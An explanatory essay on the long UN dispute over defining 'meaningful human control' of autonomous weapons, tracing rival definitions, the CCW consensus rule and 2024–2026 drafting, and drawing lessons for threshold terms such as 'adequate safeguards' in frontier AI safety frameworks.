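# What frontier AI governance can learn from the long dispute over "meaningful human control" of weapons

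## The two debates and the undefined words they depend on

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate over autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013 to describe the human involvement it thought any use of force should require. Governments took up the subject at the United Nations in Geneva that year and have never agreed on what the phrase means.

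The debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, is younger, and its central terms are just as unsettled. Companies promise "adequate safeguards" once a model has a "dangerous capability", and governments call some risks "intolerable", but their documents rarely specify the point at which any of these terms starts to apply. The resemblance has led people to ask whether AI governance is heading for the same trouble as the weapons talks. The answer depends on what the trouble in Geneva was, and "they never defined the term" is a poor description of it.

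### Autonomous weapons

The Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the 1990s, is a simple example. A crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there while its computer compares the radar signals it receives with a stored list. When a signal matches, the drone dives at the transmitter and explodes. People choose the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or checks whether anyone is near it.

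Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, sorts such systems in the usual way, by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete the task without a person. With a human on the loop, the machine performs most of the task and an overseer can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine completes the task alone, as the Harpy does after launch. Air and missile defences are an awkward case because they already have autonomous functions, since an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to react. Kakko notes that a treaty might cover them even though campaigners for a ban have had few objections to how armed forces control them today.

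UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. In September 2026 governments agreed to describe one as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage (attack) a target with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), specified that a weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, so it would cover the Harpy.

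The description is less clear about which components belong to the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Earlier drafts counted a component as part of the weapon only if it was "functionally integrated", which excluded the station because the battery can fire without weather data. The September wording requires only that the components operate together. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the combination that makes up "the weapon" could then change from one attack to the next. The chair of the talks has said that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts this. There is more agreement on the core of the description, because selecting and engaging targets without human intervention is also common to the definitions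 that Sari (2026) compares in a separate working paper, including the US Defense Department's. Governments have found it much harder to agree on how much human control such a weapon needs.

### The convention, its expert group and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that governments adopted in 1980 and that entered into force in 1983. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The main treaty holds only general provisions. The bans are in five separate agreements attached to it, called protocols, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. The governments that want binding rules on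 autonomous weapons have mostly been asking for a sixth protocol.

The Group of Governmental Experts (the "GGE") does the drafting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces its origin to three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal group, which has met since 2017. Every party may take part, along with other states, international organisations and campaign groups.

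The group cannot make law. The parties set its mandate, which for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so the mandate left open whether the result would bind anyone. The group reports to the parties, who hold a review conference about every five years to look over the whole convention and decide what to do next. In September 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its report after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, according to an automatic transcript provided by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the group was recommending that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide on the group's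 future work.

Both the group and the conference decide by consensus. *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* (2026) explains that a decision has consensus in this setting when no state formally objects to it. This differs from unanimity because a state can let a text through while disliking much of it. At the preparatory meeting, for example, Austria supported the September report but complained in the same speech that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes. Russia also welcomed the report, but repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

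The consensus rule also gives each party a veto. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 70 of the convention's 128 parties supported negotiating a binding agreement. That majority would have carried a simple vote, but under consensus a single party can block the proposal. The veto applies at every stage, from the group's mandate to its report to the conference's decision. The December 2025 draft included a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a paragraph provisionally and still reopen it later.

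There is a serious case for working by consensus. States have given it a central place in disarmament since at least a special session of the UN General Assembly in 1978, mainly with nuclear weapons in mind (UNODA, 2026). A treaty that the main military powers stay out of does not restrain the armies most likely to build the weapon. Kakko grants that such a treaty can still have influence and feed into customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do, but thinks it could not regulate a class of weapons worldwide. However, using consensus to keep those powers involved also lets them veto the rules meant for them.

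In November 2026 the review conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Jurist reported that the conference put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Thirteen years after the CCW took up the subject, there is no binding rule on autonomous weapons and no agreed definition of meaningful human control.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

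A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Familiar examples are the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term "frontier" is relative, so a model that qualified last year may not qualify today.

Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, code and images. The models' abilities emerge from training instead of being designed one by one, and developers discover them by testing, sometimes only after release. One model may be able to debug software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a contract. The same knowledge that helps a microbiology student might help someone make a pathogen, and skill at repairing software flaws is close to skill at exploiting them. A weapon has a known purpose, but with a general-purpose model, regulators and companies have to ask which abilities are dangerous and how much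 of an ability is too much.

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI company names the kinds of harm it worries about, commonly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. For each harm, the company describes a capability threshold, the level at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. It commits to testing its models against these thresholds and, when a model reaches one, adding safeguards such as tighter security against theft or filters that block dangerous requests. Many frameworks also provide for holding a model back if the safeguards are not good enough. Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and lawmakers have since written similar terms into law.

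Every step in that outline requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a test result reaches the threshold and whether the filters are good enough.

### Threshold terms and their three parts

"Meaningful" and "adequate" are both threshold terms in their respective rules. A threshold term is a word or phrase that marks the point at which a duty begins or ends. It has three parts: a quantity to be judged, a line on that quantity, and a person or body who decides which side of the line a case falls on.

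The law of negligence has long used the standard of "reasonable care". A person who injures someone by failing to take reasonable care must usually pay for the damage. A judge or jury decides whether the person took as much precaution as a prudent person would have taken in the same situation.

An English case of 1837, *Vaughan v Menlove*, shows how much depends on whose judgement counts. Menlove, a farmer, had stacked hay near a neighbour's cottages in a way that made it likely to catch fire. People warned him for weeks, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly acted on his own best judgement and that the law could ask no more. The court ruled against him because a standard that followed each person's private judgement would be no standard at all.

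The judges left "reasonable" undefined rather than listing safe ways to stack hay. Courts have since applied the word in many cases, each of which gives the next defendant a better idea of what counts as reasonable. An undefined threshold term can therefore work if somebody other than the defendant applies it. Even an exact rule, such as a speed limit, would restrain few drivers if each of them kept the only record of their own speed.

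The same three parts appear in the weapons talks. Kakko reproduces a table from the expert group's 2018 report that collects the wordings delegations had used for the human role. One column lists candidate nouns for the quantity, such as control, judgement, supervision and involvement, and another lists candidate adjectives for the line, such as meaningful, appropriate, sufficient and substantive. Delegates could combine them in dozens of ways. The table has no column for the third part, who decides.

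By December 2025 the draft had provisionally settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It gave some indication of how much control was needed by listing what control might consist of: limits on the types of target, on the duration and area of an operation and on the number of attacks, and a means of deactivating the weapon in time. But it set no figures for any of these, and "context-appropriate" lets the required amount of control vary with circumstances. The draft made states responsible for ensuring such control, reviewing the legality of their own weapons and running their own investigations when something went wrong. It gave no outside body the power to decide that a state had fallen short.

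"Adequate safeguards" has the same parts. The quantity is the strength of the protections around a model, and the line is the strength that counts as adequate for the danger. Under a purely voluntary framework, the decider is the company that built the model and wants to sell it.

### Deadlock, dilution and self-interpretation

A threshold term can fail in three ways, and people tend to run them together.

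Deadlock means the parties cannot agree and so adopt no binding rule. The expert group has had smaller deadlocks. Its 2020 session ran into April 2021 and, according to Digital Watch, ended without an agreed substantive report, leaving only a summary by the chair.

In dilution, the parties adopt or keep a rule, but only after removing or weakening its requirements. This is harder to see from outside, because someone who reads only the final text would not know that anything was missing. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, points out that the September 2026 report lost its references to ethical considerations and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons.

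Menlove's lawyers wanted self-interpretation, where the party with the duty also decides what the term means and whether it has met the duty. Russia openly took this position at the September preparatory meeting. Its delegate said that human control over such weapons is important and that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. A government can agree to "human control" on those terms without changing anything about its weapons.

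The three failures call for different evidence and different remedies. One can identify deadlock by checking whether a binding rule exists, and dilution by comparing successive drafts. Self-interpretation may leave no trace in the drafting history and becomes visible only when a hard case arises and nobody but the interested party has the authority to rule on it. A change of forum or voting rule may break a deadlock, but it would not stop a company from judging its own compliance, and an outside inspector is of little use where there is no rule to inspect against. The failures can also overlap, as deadlock and dilution did at the conference in November 2026. It launched no treaty negotiations, and the mandate it did adopt had lost the word "negotiate" because Russia objected, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for the newsletter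 of a pro-treaty group.

### Why people compare the two fields

Part of the reason is that the technology overlaps. Kakko observes that private companies now lead the development of AI while armies compete with them or buy from them, and expects a requirement for meaningful human control in either the civilian or the military field to spread to the other. In both debates, an undefined word is also the easiest thing to agree on, because the rules are supposed to limit a capability that the strongest players are racing to build, outsiders cannot easily check what those players have, and the wording has to cover systems that do not exist yet.

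The institutions are much less alike. Any of 128 governments can block a new CCW protocol by objecting. A company can publish a safety framework without anyone's permission and, where no law restricts this, can also rewrite it without permission.

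## What "meaningful human control" was supposed to mean

### The origin of the phrase

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, and had judged that this could be "entirely legal". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper published that April, compared the two statements. Somebody always sets some of the limits of a weapon's mission, so a government could field a weapon that picks its own targets and still say that humans controlled it. The group added the word "meaningful" to rule out that reading.

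The paper called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for targeting a particular object. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed fresh human thought.

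That November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) presented the idea to delegates in Geneva. It began with two cases that Article 36 expected everyone to reject. In one, a weapon roams freely and kills people without reporting back. In the other, a person is in the loop but has no meaningful control, because they press a fire button whenever a light comes on and know nothing else.

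The memo then discussed the sensor-fused shell, a weapon that armies already had. Gunners fire it over a chosen area, where its sensors search for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might match too. The commander's control therefore depends on how narrowly the sensors define a target, how large the area is, and how long the search lasts. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can know what else is there. Most later definitions use these variables.

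In 2014 the group asked states to make the requirement an explicit legal one, and in April 2016 Article 36 published a longer list of "key elements":

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability, which covers the people who produce and maintain the system as well as the commander

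The list contains no numbers, but the paper gives a rule for comparing cases. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search means less control, because people and vehicles move and the commander's aims may change. A big stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

The 2016 paper also explains why the group chose the word "meaningful". The group thought "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" were just as vague until somebody described the control itself. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning instead of something bureaucratic. The word was mainly meant to signal that more definition was needed. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls the whole phrase a "placeholder".

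The group also had a legal worry. The law of war requires people to make certain judgements about each attack, but it does not say how big an attack can be. If a weapon can search further and for longer, an army can call a larger operation "an attack" and make those judgements only once. People would then exercise less judgement, even though the wording of the law had not changed. This is probably the group's best argument for an explicit rule, since it holds however good the machines become. It also explains the words "over individual attacks", which other users of the phrase often dropped. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that people had to say whether they meant control over weapons, over their critical functions or over individual attacks.

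### Attempts to fill the placeholder

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of experts that included Article 36's staff, proposed the strictest definition. In May 2014 it told governments that control requires the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and be able to respond to changes in the target area. ICRAC also said that someone must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and that there must be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

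In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue that hardly any weapon in history would meet a standard of control that required operators to see the target fully and be able to recall the weapon. Nobody can call back a stone from a sling, and armies have fired at places they could not fully see since the catapult. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as in control. They found three components that accepted uses of weapons like this one have in common: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the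 weapon effectively. These components do not include a means of recalling the weapon after launch.

This approach keeps the definition close to what soldiers do, but it treats current practice as the standard. A definition built to fit the weapons in use can hardly show that one of them has always been under too little control. Horowitz and Scharre reply that governments would not adopt a definition that outlawed uncontroversial weapons. They are likely right about the politics, but that doesn't show that those weapons are under enough control.

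*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) proposed a legal minimum that all such lists must meet. It consists of three existing rules of war, which no reading of "meaningful human control" may weaken. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Suppose a commander can use either a precision-guided missile or a bomber with a crew. The missile may well be more accurate and so safer for civilians. Crootof would reject a definition that ruled it out for lack of human control, because that would put control ahead of civilian lives.

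Crootof also doubts that control secures accountability, which the earlier lists more or less assumed. International criminal law punishes wilful acts. If a well-informed, properly trained operator launched a well-tested weapon that then did something nobody expected and killed civilians, no one would be guilty of a crime, even though everyone would know who had been in charge.

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), drew on the theory of free will in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. On one influential view, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child has this kind of control even while driving home out of habit. The paper adapts this idea to machines, setting two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under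 the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

On this account, a person at the console is neither required nor enough. An officer may have an abort switch and still lack meaningful control if the weapon cannot detect the facts the officer cares about, such as an ambulance beside a tank. The account's weakness is that tracking is hard to inspect. A test team can measure a weapon's range, but it is less clear how the team would show that the weapon responds to enough of the right reasons.

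The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, developed a more practical approach with SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, which is how the ICRC (2021) describes the problem in a later position paper. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of control meant to narrow the range of what could happen. Controls on the weapon limit the type of target, the area and the duration, and include a way to switch it off. Controls on the environment might, for example, allow its use only where there are no civilians. Supervision lets a person watch the weapon and step in. Commanders would combine these controls to suit the case.

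Writers disagree about how far controls set beforehand can replace a person's control during the attack. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages is no substitute, and that weapons may have to run at human speed. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that attackers may meet their legal duties in some circumstances by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other circumstances call for a lot of direct involvement.

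Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also set out to fill the "placeholder", and their graded model of 2021 gives up on a single standard for all weapons. It uses a ladder of five arrangements adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
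4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human part after activation.

Only the top two arrangements are allowed by default. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For instance, a purely defensive system that fires at objects and not people could run with a human veto. Full autonomy after launch is not allowed unless the area and time are so limited that whoever launches the weapon in effect chooses the target. In every case a human must still be able to catch the machine's errors, bear criminal responsibility and make the moral decision.

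The two authors cite Britain's Brimstone missile, which in its original mode searched a designated box for targets on its own. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person choose the target with a laser. This model differs from most of the other proposals in its default rule, which states would first have to agree to. It forbids a new weapon until states agree to allow it, whereas most of the others permit the weapon until somebody shows that it lacks control.

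### The American and UN wordings

The US Defense Department has used a different phrase since 2012, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has practical content too. Horowitz and Scharre list some of the measures that come with it, including realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits and training.

The two phrases differ in their nouns, "control" and "judgement". A commander can exercise excellent judgement in deciding to launch a missile and have no control over it a second later. Article 36 treated control as the means by which human judgement affects what the machine does, so on its view judgement alone is not enough. "Appropriate levels" also allows for little human judgement where little is appropriate.

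The expert group's draft wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", keeps both "judgement" and "control", so on paper a state could not comply by judgement alone. But Article 36 had rejected the word "appropriate" in 2016 because its meaning depends on context, and the draft makes that dependence explicit. A government could accept the phrase and still argue that, for some weapons in some places, it is appropriate to have no human control after launch.

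### Two weapons under the rival definitions

A loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead, might search a 10-by-10-kilometre square for two hours, looking for the heat and outline of armoured vehicles. It dives on the first match, and its crew cannot call it back. A ship's defensive gun might instead fire automatically at fast objects that come within 2 kilometres, while an officer watches and can abort. The gun covers about 12.6 square kilometres, an eighth of the munition's area. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses those 2 kilometres in under seven seconds.

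None of the definitions was written for exactly these two weapons, but their conditions give the following results.

| Definition | Loitering munition | Ship's gun | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails where civilians may enter the area | Probably passes | Information about the context of each attack |
| ICRAC | Fails | Fails | Full awareness and time to deliberate |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the commander knows enough about the area | Passes | Enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful |
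| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Fails where civilians may be present | Passes if it can tell attackers from friendly aircraft | Response to the morally relevant facts |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Needs tighter limits or an empty area | Passes | The combination of controls |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Passes if states have agreed to the exception | Defensive use with a human veto |

How the munition fares depends a good deal on where the square is. If it lies over farmland with a main road, a lorry at 50 kilometres per hour crosses it in 12 minutes, so the vehicles on the road could be completely replaced ten times during the search. What the commander knew at launch is soon out of date. This attack looks nearly as bad under Horowitz and Scharre's test as it does under Article 36's, because nobody has enough information to ensure that it is lawful.

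If the square were instead in an empty desert where surveillance had found only an enemy tank column, the attack would meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. It would probably meet Article 36's too, although two hours is a long time for the surveillance picture to stay accurate. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model would still forbid the attack, because no person confirms the target after launch and the search area is far too wide for the person launching the weapon to have chosen the target. The definitions therefore differ on whether good information at launch can replace a later human decision.

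Adding a radio link that lets the crew abort meets only one of ICRAC's three conditions. It makes no difference under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, which doesn't require recall. It moves the munition one step up Amoroso and Tamburrini's ladder, to a human veto, but they accept a veto only for defence against objects, and this munition would also attack the people inside the tanks. Shrinking the search to one square kilometre and ten minutes does more under most of the definitions, since it cuts the area by a factor of 100 and the time by a factor of 12.

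There is less disagreement about the gun. Only ICRAC's conditions rule it out, since nobody can deliberate about an incoming missile in seven seconds. Crootof's legal minimum matters here because waiting for someone to deliberate could get the crew killed. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems of this general kind by 2015.

An abort button guarantees less control than it seems to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots. The tracking condition is useful here because it concerns whether the system could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. Most of the other definitions start with what the human knew and could do.

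### Was the term essentially contested?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as "democracy" and "art", give rise to disputes that no argument can finally settle, even though every side has good reasons. People use such a concept to praise what they apply it to. It has several parts, which people rank differently, and it stays open to revision as circumstances change. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and all claim to follow the same original model, as rival democrats might all appeal to the same revolution. If "meaningful human control" were a concept of this kind, no amount of drafting would have produced an agreed definition.

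Crootof found nearly as many understandings of "meaningful human control" as there were writers on it, and imagined three states that all endorse it. The first takes it to mean that a human approves each of the weapon's actions, the second that a human can veto them, and the third only that a human wrote the program. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, wanted states to adopt the standard but called it "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone refined it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still reported broad agreement on the ideal but no universally accepted definition.

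There is also a reasonable case that the definitions converge. Kakko thinks the many alternative phrases used in the UN talks mean essentially the same thing. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier surveys, including *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), to list four elements that existing definitions share: operators have the training and information to make informed decisions; they have a means of intervening and the time to use it; designers and testers have made the system predictable and reliable; and a framework of accountability covers the system's whole life.

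This overstates the agreement somewhat, because Horowitz and Scharre expressly reject a general requirement to be able to abort after launch, and the munition failed ICRAC's third condition because it lacked that ability. Even so, the definitions mostly measure the same things, and a dispute over how large an area is too large is not essentially contested in Gallie's sense. It resembles a dispute over a speed limit, where people can keep disagreeing for good reasons and still settle on a number. The parties also lack the shared model that Gallie's account requires, and instead share a picture of failure, in which a person presses a button whenever a light comes on.

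The part of the dispute about why control matters at all does fit Gallie's description. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. The first sees human control as a way to make sure attacks obey existing law, so a machine that obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers would need less of it. The second sees control as a separate requirement, so a lawful attack could still be wrong without it. Some in the second school appeal to human dignity and hold that a person must make the decision to kill, however accurate the machine is. People who disagree about the reason for a rule can often still agree on the rule, and both schools could accept a limit on the munition's area and time.

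Experts had therefore agreed on most of what to measure and on some easy cases, but not on how much control was enough. That was sufficient to begin negotiating limits, so the nature of the concept is a poor excuse for the lack of a definition.

### The proposal to replace "control" with "command"

Hepworth and colleagues report this common ground but propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, in which officers say what they want and why, set limits, and leave the method to their subordinates. They think "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it. In their view, it makes little sense to build autonomous systems and then hold them back so that a person can keep up, and an enemy can make direct control impossible by jamming the radio link.

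Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any departure from it that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should, because the vehicle served the commander's larger purpose of saving the soldier.

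The vehicle is a sympathetic case because the worst it can do is arrive late or get caught. The same freedom is harder to accept in the loitering munition. Its commander wants to stop a tank column, but the column drives out of the 10-kilometre square while the link is down. A munition that followed the tanks would also be serving the commander's purpose. But the commander could know who else might be in danger because the munition was confined to the square, and for Article 36 and for Boulanin and colleagues, that limit is a large part of control.

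Hepworth and colleagues want guardrails, including constraints on the machine's decisions and extensive training of people and machines together. They also accept that the mutual trust between officers and soldiers does not carry over to machines. But they would hold the military unit as a whole accountable and rely less on any one person's ability to understand and override the machine. This is hard to reconcile with the tracing condition, which requires the outcome to lead back to at least one human. Their phrase also keeps the word "meaningful", so somebody would still have to decide how far a machine can exceed a limit before its commander is no longer meaningfully in command.

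## How the consensus rule shaped the text

The experts' definitions gave governments enough to start bargaining over limits on area, time and targets, but thirteen years of talks produced a non-binding report and a mandate that avoids the word "negotiate". Some governments had their own reasons for wanting loose wording, but the consensus rule also mattered because it determined whose objections changed the text.

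### How a proposal becomes an agreed text

The expert group works in five steps:

1. The parties to the convention give the group a mandate, which sets out what it may produce and by when.
2. The chair writes a draft from the governments' proposals, collects comments in formal and informal meetings, and issues new versions.
3. When governments disagree over a word, the drafters put it in square brackets, often beside a rival wording.
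4. Governments accept paragraphs provisionally, on the understanding that nobody is committed to any part until everybody accepts the whole.
5. The chair asks whether anyone objects to the complete text. If nobody does, the chair brings down the gavel and the group has adopted it.

The report then goes to the parties, who need another consensus to act on it.

The fourth step makes late objections powerful. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 looked nearly finished. Only one phrase was still in brackets, and the opening lines recorded that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording. But provisional acceptance commits a government to little, and by the end everyone else has years of work to lose, so one government's objection to a single paragraph puts pressure on all the others.

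The last session followed months of preparation. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Robert in den Bosch, opened the session by reviewing the year's work. He had issued a revised draft on 5 June, held three consultations that month, and turned the draft into a full report on 7 July. On 11 August he circulated further suggestions, which the parties discussed on three more days. The session began on 31 August and had 30 hours of meeting time. Divided equally among 128 parties, that gave each one 14 minutes to discuss about twenty substantive paragraphs.

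The parties also need consensus for their working arrangements. They cut their 2025 annual meeting from three planned days to one. Delegations skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. At the August 2026 session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that its acceptance would lapse if campaign groups made accusations against any state party.

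### From "discuss" to "formulate", 2014 to 2023

The parties moved slowly, as the group's successive instructions show. In 2013 they told the chair of the first informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch. After the formal group replaced the informal meetings in 2017, each chair drafted a report with conclusions and recommendations for the parties to adopt, the US Congressional Research Service (2025) reports.

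In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, their first substantial result. Several restate what governments had already accepted, such as that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that the parties agreed human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". Requiring responsibility is weaker than requiring control, because a court can hold a commander responsible for a weapon that nobody could have stopped. Another principle calls for "human-machine interaction" but allows it to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, which could cover anything from approving each shot to writing the software.

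The next review conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The conference told the group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus. A measure could be a treaty article or a training manual.

The 2023 mandate was more specific about what to produce. It called for elements of an instrument, formulated "without prejudging its nature", so governments that wanted a treaty could regard the elements as draft clauses and opponents could regard them as a list of ideas. The phrase also made it easier to agree. In September 2026 Portugal reminded the other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty and therefore had more room to be flexible, and France made a similar appeal. The same phrase later gave some delegations a reason to reject any wording that sounded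 like a treaty.

### The rolling text, 2024 to March 2026

In den Bosch introduced the rolling text at the second session of 2024, which combined governments' proposals from the first. Campaigners were gloomy, and Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, under the headline "The Minority Wins Again at the CCW", that the group could hardly be further from a meaningful outcome. This was too pessimistic about at least one part of the text, because by November the group had provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it.

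The December 2025 draft included a description, but it also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It directed states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

That draft used the words "it is prohibited" where it restated existing law, which already barred attacking civilians with these weapons and using ones that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. It used only "should" for the newer material, a list of practical steps for keeping people in control, such as limits on the duration and area of an operation. A government could therefore accept the strongest sentences without giving up much that was still legal, and most of what would have changed an army's behaviour was only advice.

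According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the group met on 2 March 2026. By the end of the week over 70 had, including a group of African states. That same week the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith describes the state of mind of the person giving the order, so the American proposal would have set no requirements for the weapon itself. Many delegations objected to the phrase. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegates reach agreement by deleting one paragraph after another.

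### The last week of drafting

On 1 September 2026, campaigners still supported the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, urged governments to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it. By then, the draft included provisions to ensure that autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

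None of those four words appears in the December 2025 draft, which required only that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The additions were useful because they describe properties of the weapon itself, which are easier to test than whether a commander adequately anticipated its effects. A test team can run a weapon a thousand times and count how often it behaves as expected, and investigators can check whether its records let them reconstruct a strike.

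In den Bosch, the chair, deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons from the revised draft he circulated on Thursday 3 September. His explanation, in the United Nations transcript, shows how a provision that many governments support can be lost under a consensus rule. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" would have suggested that states were free to ignore duties they already had. No verb was acceptable to everyone, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the loss.

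He made smaller changes for the same purpose. An earlier version required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, the new version required only that these can be understood.

Fifteen delegations spoke before lunch and none rejected the draft. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it as it was. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that any further deletion or dilution would put the whole package at risk. Brazil called further dilution "untenable", and Belgium said the only way to build from there was up. Russia welcomed the draft but wanted more "fine-tuning". The United States thought the text was a strong enough basis for continuing and called the remaining work, mainly stating the law accurately, "really a technical exercise".

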